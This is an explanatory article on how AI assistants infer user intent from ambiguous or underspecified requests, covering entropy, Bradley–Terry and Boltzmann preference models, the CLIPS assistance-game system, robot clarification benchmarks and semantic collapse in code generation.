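# How AI assistants infer what an ambiguous request means, and where simple models of human preference fail

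## What makes a request ambiguous, and what an assistant can do about it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People tell the assistant what they want in ordinary language, and their requests are often ambiguous, meaning that they have two or more readings that call for different responses. The assistant cannot directly observe a person's intent, which is the task or result they have in mind. It has to infer intent from the words, what it knows about the person and the situation, and a general picture of what people like, which it acquires in training.

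Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that speakers omit details because a listener can usually fill them in from the setting. An assistant often has less information about the setting than a human listener would. Its general model of people is also simplified, resting on a few mathematical assumptions about how people choose.

### One request with four gaps

Take the request "book me a flight to London on Friday".

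A request can be ambiguous because some of its words have two meanings. "London" could mean the capital of the United Kingdom or a city in Ontario that also has an airport. "Friday", written on a Wednesday, could mean in two days or in nine. The user has one meaning in mind and could immediately say which.

It also leaves out the departure city, the return date and the budget. A request is underspecified when it omits a detail the assistant needs to tell the result the user wants from others that look acceptable. Hundreds of different bookings would satisfy this one, even though every word in it is clear.

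Users also have preferences they don't state. Most people would rather not change planes twice or leave at five in the morning, but few would think to write that down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic wants Claude to behave, calls these preferences "background desiderata", standards a user might not mention even when asked to spell out the final goal. Its example is a programmer who wants a fix in the language the program already uses. Users will probably not think of such a preference when asked an open question like "anything else I should know?", but they will notice it when a result violates it.

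Last, the user may not have decided what they want. Perhaps they are still unsure whether to stay the weekend, or whether the meeting needs a trip at all. The assistant then has no settled preference to infer, and the options it lists may influence the decision. OpenAI touches on this in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, the company considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what the user wants deep down. It wants ChatGPT to help the user think, and never to treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

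Researchers also classify ambiguity in other ways, and their categories do not match. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, compared four earlier schemes and found that two of them classify the same question ("Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?") differently, one as missing an element and the other as having a gap between its literal and implied meaning. The paper proposes three classes: syntactic (the sentence parses in two ways), semantic (a word or phrase is unclear) and contextual (the surrounding facts are missing). *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has a class for an undetermined perspective, which would cover a request for the "fastest" flight, because "fastest" could refer to time in the air or time from door to door.

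The label "underspecified" causes the most trouble. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, uses it only for requests that nobody could complete without the missing information, and calls a request ambiguous when each reading leads to a complete answer. By that definition, a booking request is underspecified if it lacks a departure city, but not if it only lacks a seat preference. The broader sense given above covers both cases, and it suits assistants better because an assistant can complete a booking and still get it wrong. *AM-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by classifying each gap by whether the information is ambiguous or absent, and by whether it concerns the goal, the context or a constraint.

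### Belief and entropy

An assistant that cannot see the user's intent can still judge some readings more likely than others. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the different readings. Zhang and Choi write this as P(y = y\*|x), the probability, given the request x, that the response y is the intended response y\*. The belief depends heavily on context. A user in Manchester who asks for a flight to London almost certainly means the one in England, but a user in Toronto could well mean the one in Ontario.

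Entropy measures how evenly a belief is spread. With two readings of probability p and q, it is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

and the unit is the bit. If this Friday and next Friday each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two readings allow. If the split is 90% to 10%, it falls to 0.47 bits. A certain reading has an entropy of zero, and four equally likely readings have 2 bits.

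Zhang and Choi's method estimates the probability of each reading by simulating the user. The language model writes a clarifying question whose answer would show which reading the user meant, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in each group is the estimated probability of that reading. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", which is translated differently depending on whether the trunk is part of a car or a piece of luggage, the simulated answers split 60% to 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. For the question of how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the answers meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, an entropy of 0.72 bits.

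The method simulates users instead of just measuring how much the assistant's answers vary, because answers can vary for two reasons. The assistant may lack the fact, or it may be unable to tell which fact the user wants, and a user's reply resolves only the second problem. The method's main weakness is that it measures the model's own estimate of what users mean. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that the true distribution of intended meanings shifts with time, place and person, and that collecting it is not feasible.

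Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. A 90/10 split between two interpretations matters much more when buying a nonrefundable ticket than when choosing the font of a memo. The decision to ask therefore depends on the value of information, which is how much the result is expected to improve if the assistant hears an answer before acting.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, an early attempt to measure how well language models narrow down an ambiguous task. It used deliberately simple sentences, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The solver had to work out which of the two features counted and label each sentence X or Y accordingly. Sometimes the instruction named the feature, and sometimes it left a blank, so the solver could identify the feature only from a series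 of labelled examples. AmbiBench had six such tasks, in three pairs.

When the instruction named the feature, human participants scored perfectly on all tasks but one, and two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close. The other models did poorly, including large ones without that training and small ones with it. When solvers had to learn from up to twenty examples, the best model beat the human participants, though Tamkin and colleagues caution that people tire over twenty rounds. Humans and models all fell short of an ideal learner that guesses at random until the examples rule out one reading and is always right afterwards. The team then trained an ordinary model further on just 272 ambiguous examples, and it caught up with the best model on tasks it had not seen. The same training without the ambiguity did not help. These models are now obsolete, and the test allowed only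 two readings of each task and didn't let solvers ask questions. But it showed that a model can be good at a task and still fail to recognize when that task is the intended one, and that it can learn to do so with training.

### Five responses

Faced with the flight request, an assistant can do one of five things, or combine them.

1. Pick a reading silently. It books Friday's nine o'clock to Heathrow and reports that the flight is booked.
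2. State an assumption and proceed. It writes that it takes "Friday" to mean this Friday, and books.
3. Ask. It holds off until the user says which Friday.
4. Answer several readings at once. It shows the best flight for each Friday.
5. Act and accept correction. It reserves a fare that the user can cancel free of charge, and changes the booking if the user objects.

Tanjim and colleagues compare three of these for systems that answer questions. Silent choice, which here means rewriting the question without showing the user ("How many do I have?" becomes "How many segments do I have?"), never interrupts anyone. It is also the riskiest, since the user can't catch a mistake in the rewritten question and the mistake affects every later step. Asking carries little risk, but it takes an extra call to the model and annoys people when it happens too often. The risk of covering several readings is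 in between, because the user can see what the system did, but the answer is longer. They reached these ratings by argument, without an experiment, and conclude that no single policy is enough. Their ratings also apply only to answering questions, and mistakes are more serious when an assistant takes actions. For example, it can describe flights on both Fridays, but it should not buy both.

The companies that build assistants recommend combining approaches. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells an assistant facing unclear intent to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions "as appropriate". When it acts on the user's behalf, it should also limit the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. In OpenAI's worked example, a user planning a trip to London supplies the dates, the departure airport, the area for the hotel and a saved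 travel account. The model reply fills the remaining gaps with non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then asks for corrections before booking anything. Clubic reports the same budget and deadline in the 2026 revision. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended reply proposes archiving them instead, so that a misunderstanding can be undone in a few clicks.

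OpenAI tells the assistant to assume the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being" when the user hasn't stated their own, and to skip trivial questions. This assumption gives each possible reading of a request a starting probability, and it serves people with ordinary tastes best. The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec also tells the model to use what it knows about the particular user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a case in which a user compares job offers. The model may apply a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the user correct it. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, interprets the new text as telling the model to cover several readings where it can and to ask for clarification as needed.

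Askell and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of how literally to read a request. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should look for the most plausible reading and ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Neither this guidance nor OpenAI's "as appropriate" specifies how much doubt justifies asking.

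### Where the picture of preference comes from

Whether a reading of a request is plausible depends on who is judging, so the assistant needs a substitute for that person's judgment. A language model trained only to continue text has no measure of whether a reply is good. Developers commonly supply one through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers begin by showing people a request with two candidate responses and asking which is better, because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one consistently. They use many thousands of these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a numerical score to a response to a given request. They adjust the reward model until the responses people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The assistant then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training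 procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The raters' interpretation of an ambiguous request therefore affects the assistant only through their choices.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

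P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose response A states its assumption about Friday and scores 2, while response B books without stating the assumption and scores 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A difference of 3 would give 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

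Developers who use the formula assume that each response has the same score for every rater and that disagreement is noise. A 73/27 split could come from raters who all mildly prefer A, or from a population in which 73% always want the assumption stated and 27% never do. The formula assigns the same scores in both cases, which becomes a problem when an assistant has to serve the 27%.

The second formula describes people who act, where Bradley–Terry describes people who judge. Researchers use it to work backwards from what someone chose to what that person values. A Boltzmann-rational person, in a term borrowed from physics, picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value):

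P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Say three flights are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a traveller. With β = 1, the traveller takes the best flight 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β = 3, the traveller takes the best flight 95% of the time. With β = 0, the traveller chooses at random, taking each flight a third of the time. If there are only two options and β is 1, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry, with values in place of scores.

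The formula assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them, that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and that mistakes are otherwise random. Habits violate this assumption. A traveller who always clicks the top result on a site that sorts by departure time will repeatedly book the earliest flight. An assistant using the formula will conclude that the traveller prefers early flights, and will become more confident with each booking.

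## A helper in a simulated room: why a literal reading leaves several actions equally good

People often keep an instruction short because the listener can see what they are doing. "Can you hold that door?" could refer to any door in a building, but if the speaker is walking toward one, the listener can tell which they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that uses this kind of evidence, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS estimates which goal would explain both a person's brief request and their movements so far. It operates in an assistance game, a formal problem in which the assistant shares the person's goal but does not know what it is.

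### Two simulated worlds

The first test world, Doors, Keys & Gems, is a grid puzzle. The person wants one of four coloured gems, which often lie behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The assistant can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it cannot pick up a gem. The team wrote 30 problems, each ending in a single instruction. In one, the person asks for the red key when the map has three red keys. In another, the person says "this" door while standing equally close to two.

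VirtualHome simulates a household, and the team wrote 25 problems for it about setting tables, gathering ingredients and serving drinks. Each problem has 6 or 12 possible goals. In a typical problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but a good assistant infers from the plates that it should bring three of each.

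### Why a literal reading ends in a tie

A literal listener uses only the conventional meaning of the words, while a pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose them. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the difference with the sentence "I ate some of the cookies". It is literally true even if the speaker ate them all. But a speaker who had eaten them all would have said "all", so most listeners understand "some but not all".

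Here is an invented example of what a literal reading does to an assistant's choice. A room holds two red keys. The west key leads to a blue gem and the east key to a yellow one, and the user says "pass me the red key". The words fit both keys equally well, so a literal listener gives each a probability of 50%. Suppose the key the user wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Fetching the west key then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and so does fetching the east key. An assistant that chooses by the Boltzmann formula takes the west key with probability

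exp(0.5β) / (exp(0.5β) + exp(0.5β)) = 1/2

β cancels because the two options are equally good. With three matching keys, the assistant picks each with probability 1/3, and with n keys, 1/n. If its belief is instead split 51% to 49% between two keys, their expected values differ by 0.02, and even with β = 5 it picks the likelier key only 52% of the time.

A programmer can remove the randomness with a fixed rule, such as always taking the nearest key. That makes the assistant predictable, but no better informed. If the user is equally likely to want either key, the rule is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. For a particular user it can be worse, since someone who always wants the far key will never get it. A rule beats the coin only if it happens to match what users want, and in that case the distance to the key was evidence that belonged in the belief from the start. (The even split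 holds for an assistant that computes values this way; a language model that simply writes an answer may favour one reading heavily.)

Now suppose that the user took a step toward the west door before speaking. Someone who wants the blue gem would make that move 40% of the time, and someone who wants the yellow gem 10% of the time, so the move is four times likelier under one goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each goal by the probability of the move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

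blue: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

yellow: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

P(blue, given the step) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

The assistant's belief is now 80/20, so the two keys are no longer tied. The west key has an expected value of 0.8 against 0.2 for the other, and with β = 5 the assistant takes it 95% of the time. A second step with the same likelihood ratio would raise the belief to 94%. All the new information came from the user's movement, since the instruction is as ambiguous as before.

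### How CLIPS combines words and movements

CLIPS does the same calculation on a larger scale. It starts from a list of every goal the person could have, all equally likely. For each goal it computes a joint plan, the moves that the person and the assistant would make if they were working toward that goal together. Then it scores each goal by how well the plan fits what the person did and said:

P(goal | movements, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(movements | plan) × P(words | plan)

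The symbol ∝ means that the scores still need rescaling to add up to 1.

CLIPS computes the probability of the person's movements by assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational, with the cost of reaching the goal in place of value. Someone who wants the yellow gem mostly takes steps that bring it closer and occasionally makes a mistake. CLIPS considers 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32, so it can give less weight to the steps of a person who seems to wander. In the key puzzle, it also considers four sets of costs, because some people hand over more of the work than others.

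To calculate the probability of the words, CLIPS needs a model of how people talk. It assumes that a speaker looks some way ahead in the plan and mentions only a few actions, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. It writes each possible selection of actions as a formal command. A language model, prompted with examples of commands paired with everyday sentences, then estimates how likely someone expressing that command would be to use the person's actual words. The language model is used only for this estimate, not to choose the goal or the action.

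In the problem with three red keys, CLIPS calculates that the yellow gem is the most likely goal and fetches the red key needed to reach it. Because each plan covers the rest of the route, CLIPS can also fetch things the person didn't mention. When the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, it fetches both.

CLIPS leaves the assistant's past movements out of the calculation, because an assistant that had not yet moved would otherwise count its own stillness as evidence that the person needs no help.

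To choose an action, CLIPS averages the cost of each action over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, so it can sometimes act without settling on one goal. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. The person is more likely to want the blue gem than the green one. Door 2 gives the quickest route to the blue gem but puts the green gem out of reach, while Door 3 leads to both, so CLIPS unlocks Door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with an assistant that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that goal were certain. That assistant opened Door 2 in 66% of cases.

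### How well it worked

The team compared CLIPS with several simpler assistants. Two use the same planning machinery, but one receives only the person's words and the other only their movements. Two literal assistants work out which command the words express, without considering the person's goal or movements. If several objects fit the command, one literal assistant picks among them at random and the other picks whichever is most efficient to reach. The team also compared CLIPS with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images.

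The researchers also recruited 100 people in the United States, who each judged 15 of the key puzzles. They watched the person's moves, read the instruction, ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal, and marked the keys or doors the robot should deal with. They earned a bonus if their ticked gems included the true goal, but the bonus shrank with every extra gem they ticked.

The table gives the results for Doors, Keys & Gems. Precision is the share of an assistant's selected keys and doors that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct keys and doors that it selected. Plan length is the number of steps to the goal relative to CLIPS, which is set to 1.

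| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, most efficient match | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, random match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

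The two literal assistants broke ties arbitrarily, one by choosing a random match and the other by choosing the most efficient match. Choosing the most efficient match improved the selection slightly, by about the margin of error, and saved no steps. The plan lengths overstate the harm of a wrong choice, though, because both assistants stopped helping after they carried out the command.

The words-only assistant did much better than the literal ones, although it knew nothing about the person's movements. So most of the improvement in choosing keys and doors came from considering which plan would lead someone to say these words. Movements did more to improve the estimate of the goal, which rose from 0.55 to 0.74. Movements alone were weak evidence at the moment of the instruction, but when the movements-only assistant kept updating its belief as the person carried on, its precision rose from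 0.43 to 0.88.

In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from movements alone. The literal assistant's plans were 48% longer.

CLIPS also agreed closely with people. Its estimates of the goal correlated at 0.93 with the average human rating, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. The median participant's correlations with the same averages were 0.85 and 0.87.

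GPT-4V did little better than chance, which is 0.25 with four gems. This result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V had to read the map from a picture, while CLIPS received an exact description of every key and door. GPT-4V's written explanations included the correct rule that a red door needs a red key, but they also mentioned labels that weren't on the map and overlooked which gems were behind which doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that weak spatial reasoning and planning might be the cause. Planning from text has since improved greatly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that GPT-3.5 solved none of their 360 planning tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planning program solved 234. But their tasks state the goal outright, so the results don't show that these models can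 work out a goal from a picture and a vague request.

CLIPS's good results depend on its worlds being small. It checks every possible goal and command, and its designers acknowledge that this stops working when there are too many. Nobody could list every possible goal behind the flight request in the previous section. The designers also decided by hand which actions a speaker would think worth mentioning, and they wrote the test instructions themselves, based on how people had talked in exploratory studies. To measure plan length, they used a simulated person who followed a sensible plan. Real people are less orderly, and an assistant with a wrong model of the person can be confidently wrong. In one of the key puzzles, the person's moves were inefficient for their actual goal, so CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and gave the wrong help, while the assistant that drew goals at random sometimes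 got it right.

CLIPS also has no way to ask a question, which its designers list as the natural next step.

### What a phrase reveals about later choices

CLIPS uses language to infer what a person wants now, but the same words can also help predict what they will want next time. Suppose a traveller chooses an expensive flight by saying "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Because they mentioned the airline and not the price, the airline probably matters more to them, and they may still prefer a cheaper flight when the airline is the same. An assistant that only books the flight learns none of this, and one that considers the flight's features but ignores the wording could conclude that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights.

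*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with a game for two people, a customer and an assistant. The customer received a made-up set of preferences, with a weight between −1 and 1 for each of eight flight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In the first of six rounds, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In later rounds, with new flights, the assistant could choose without help or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, so the customer had a reason to say things that would still be useful later. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games.

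Some customers only identified a flight ("i like the flight that is \$64"). Others described their tastes at length, and many did something in between, as in "one stop that is short". Lin and colleagues therefore modelled the speaker as a mixture:

P(words | preferences) = α × P(words that point to the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe the preferences)

With α = 1, the assistant uses the words only to identify a flight, then learns from that flight's features. With α = 0, it learns only from what the words reveal about the customer's tastes. The full model used α = 0.5. The researchers tested each model by having it estimate a customer's preferences, then checking how often those estimates led to the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three.

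The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the model that used only descriptions of taste and 52.8% for the one that used only the chosen flights. Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. The full model's small advantage over descriptions alone grew as the game went on. Customers tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them, while each new choice of flight also gave information about features they never mentioned.

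These kinds of message are still hard to tell apart. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" could express a lasting preference for JetBlue, or "jetblue" could just be the easiest way to identify a cheap flight. A hypothetical model that always knew whether to rely on the description or the choice would have reached 62.9%. The evaluation used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

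Sumers and colleagues examined when this kind of inference is worth making. Their participants played guides advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. A guide could give an instruction ("take the spotted red mushroom") or a description ("spotted mushrooms are worth +1"). Some tourists visited only the patch in front of them, and others went on to one or three more patches without the guide. In the final data, which contained 2,772 messages from 99 people, guides mostly gave instructions when there was a single patch and descriptions when there were more.

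If a literal listener is told to take the spotted red mushroom and then reaches a patch without one, it treats every mushroom there as equally good and picks at random. A pragmatic listener infers which preferences would have led the guide to give that instruction, and may conclude that spots are desirable. This inference raised the average reward in future patches by 0.42 points for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 points for the 1,569 descriptions.

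The loss came from the model's wrong assumption that guides would say whatever led to the best choices, even if that meant exaggerating, so it treated "+1" as possibly meaning "+2". The participants almost always told the truth, so the literal listener's reading was right. Over all the messages, pragmatic inference still raised the average reward from 0.79 to 0.94. An assistant has most to gain from it when someone names an action without giving the reason. When the user has already stated the preference, there is less to infer and more chance of reading something into it.

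### Later tests with robots

When no movements or earlier remarks break the tie, the assistant needs to notice it and ask. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this when they plan for a kitchen robot. The dataset has 1,000 pairs of written tasks, produced with the help of language models and checked by hand. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but one is ambiguous. In one pair, the robot should make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the first task and "a mug" in the second. The second task is ambiguous because the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one.

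The robot should not ask about everything the wording leaves open. Ivanova and colleagues classify the choice of mug as a matter of preference, which calls for a question. Such cases make up 42% of the pairs. In the rest, common sense or safety should decide. A robot making toast should use the toaster without asking, and one heating food in a microwave should choose a microwave-safe plate.

Three of the five methods in the test use conformal prediction. The model proposes several actions and scores them, and the method keeps every action whose score passes a threshold. The threshold is set using examples with known answers, so that the kept actions include the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks for clarification if several do. The other two methods are simpler: in one, the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", and in the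 other, the robot never asks.

All of them did poorly. The robots typically either always asked or never asked, whatever the kind of ambiguity. In preference tasks that depended on the choice of object, the options that conformal prediction kept overlapped with the correct set by less than 20%. The plain "certain" or "uncertain" label usually gave more accurate options than the more elaborate methods. Ivanova and colleagues attribute part of the failure to overconfidence, because the models, especially GPT models, scored their top-ranked option far above the others. CLIPS had avoided this problem by using language models without the later training on instructions and human preferences, because those models spread their probabilities more widely.

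AmbiK used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all of which are now old. It also deliberately removed the context that CLIPS relies on. "Put the cup on the kitchen table" counts as ambiguous in AmbiK whenever there are several cups, even though a real user might have asked for the ceramic cup a minute earlier. The results therefore show how poorly these models recognized that several actions were equally good, but are little evidence of how well they could have used context to choose one.

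More recent work on robots that see their surroundings reports similar trouble. According to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), robotic agents that answer questions about a scene fail to recognize when a question is ambiguous or underspecified. Larger models, better prompts, reasoning and further training brought only superficial gains, because the models relied on cues in the text instead of the visual evidence. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* that requests like "I'm thirsty" are difficult partly because robots interact too little with their surroundings. Their system explores the room to find suitable objects. *CLARA* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for assuming that the first instruction contains everything the user wants. Its robot asks targeted questions until it has turned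 a request such as "clean this room" into a specific picture of the finished room.

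## Code written from incomplete descriptions: one reading or many

A language model that simply writes an answer may follow the same reading every time, unlike the literal listener with two red keys. This matters because several tools detect ambiguous requests by sampling, which means giving a model the same request repeatedly and checking whether the answers differ.

Ambiguous requests are convenient to study in programming because researchers can run two programs on the same inputs and see whether the results match. Essays are harder to compare because they can differ in many ways that don't matter.

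### Grouping programs by what they do

MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, includes a task to find the "maximum value" in a list that mixes numbers and text. The description doesn't say which items count. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times, and its programs always looked for the largest number of any kind. The exercise's tests accept only the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "pear", the programs would return 7.5, but the tests require 3. All the programs failed, and because they agreed, nothing showed that the description had a second reading. This is called semantic collapse, which happens when repeated samples from a model all follow one reading although the request allows several.

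When a model collapses to one reading of a description, tools like ClarifyGPT (Mu et al., 2024) can miss the ambiguity. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs from one description, runs them on the same test inputs, and groups those that give the same results. If there is more than one group, it treats the description as ambiguous and asks the user about the difference. If there is only one, it returns a program without asking.

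Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 MBPP exercises, 164 similar Python tasks from HumanEval, and 182 LiveCodeBench competition problems recent enough that the models should not have seen them in training. Each MBPP exercise came in three altered versions: an ambiguous one with several plausible readings, an incomplete one missing a requirement, and a contradictory one with conflicting requirements. The HumanEval and LiveCodeBench tasks had one underspecified version each. The original tests still defined the intended behaviour.

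For each description, the researchers sampled programs one at a time and compared each one's results with those of the first. They stopped as soon as one behaved differently. If all the programs behaved alike up to the limit, usually 10 programs, they counted the task as collapsed.

### How often the samples agreed

The altered descriptions made the programs more varied. On average, two programs for the same task were 2.79 times as likely to give different results on a random test input as with the original descriptions. But the effect varied widely between tasks. With 10 samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks still produced only one behaviour, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 samples, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

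The 73.0% and 23.8% figures are both for Qwen3 on the ambiguous exercises, so for about half of those tasks, a second behaviour appeared only after the tenth program. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure for the contradictory exercises fell only slightly, from 64.6% to 61.6%.

Collapse is harmless when the model picks the reading the user wants. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental when all the programs behave alike and none passes the tests. Even with the original descriptions, detrimental collapse occurred with 10 samples on at least 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. With the altered descriptions, the MBPP rate rose to between 23% and 55%, which is 1.45 to 5.53 times the original rate. The HumanEval rate rose to 1.07 to 3.67 times the original, and the LiveCodeBench rate stayed the same or fell slightly.

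The table separates the two kinds of collapse for GPT-4.1-mini with 10 samples. The harmless share is the total minus the share that collapsed onto a wrong reading.

| Altered description | All programs alike | Harmless | Wrong reading | Wrong reading, original description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 27.3% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 23.8% | 32.3% | 11.1% |
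| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 7.4% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2% | 65.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 21.4% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

Results were best on HumanEval partly because its descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which supply some of the information missing from the altered wording. The LiveCodeBench results are weak evidence about ambiguity, since the model settled on a wrong answer just as often when the description was complete. Those problems are hard, and a model can make the same mistake every time even when it understands the description. The contradictory exercises are unfair for a different reason. No program can satisfy conflicting requirements, so a human programmer would have to guess too.

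"Wrong" also means only that a program fails tests the model can't see. For the mixed list, many users would probably prefer the largest number of any kind. Most of the flaws studied were added deliberately, so the rates don't show how often collapse happens with real users' requests.

### How many identical answers are enough

Suppose a model follows some other reading with probability ε each time it writes a program. The chance that k independent programs all miss that reading is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the number of programs must be at least

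k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 28.4, so k is 29. In other words, if 29 programs all behave alike, we can be 95% confident that the model follows other readings no more than 10% of the time.

The usual sample sizes give a much weaker guarantee. By the same formula, if 10 programs all match, other readings could still have a combined probability of up to about 26%. With 25 matching programs, the limit is about 11%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over \$391 for the MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with \$13.04 for 10 programs per task.

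More randomness helps a little. Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose less likely words more often. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate of wrong collapse on the original MBPP exercises from 15.1% to 10.3%.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs can distinguish the readings. ClarifyGPT has to generate its own inputs, while the main experiment used the benchmarks' inputs. When the researchers switched to 1,000 generated inputs per task, Claude's rate of wrong collapse rose by 3% to 14% in relative terms on most of the altered benchmarks, but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench. Even unlimited samples couldn't show what the user wants, because the formula only describes what the model is likely to write.

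### Where answers do vary

Other studies have found plenty of variation. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 programming tasks, each with four ambiguous versions. In one version, the program should "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it could keep one copy of each number, or drop the repeated numbers entirely and return 1, 3, 5.

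The team had each model write five programs per description and measured the share of program pairs that differed on at least one test. On HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised that share from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 5.67% to 22.07% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. When the researchers pooled the programs of five models, the share rose only from 30.60% to 36.45%. On the harder BigCodeBench tasks, it rose from 22.80% to 31.42% for GPT-4 and from 51.04% to 57.28% for the pooled programs.

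Comparing different models therefore reveals more disagreement, but most of it occurs even when the description is clear. A tool that treated every difference between models as a sign of ambiguity would raise many false alarms.

These results are compatible with frequent collapse. If five programs split three to two between two behaviours, 6 of the 10 pairs differ. A rate of 28% could therefore mean that the programs split this way on 47% of tasks and never differ on the other 53%. An average over pairs can't show how many tasks produce no differences, which is what matters for detection. The models, from 2023 and 2024, are also older than those Richter and Papadakis used.

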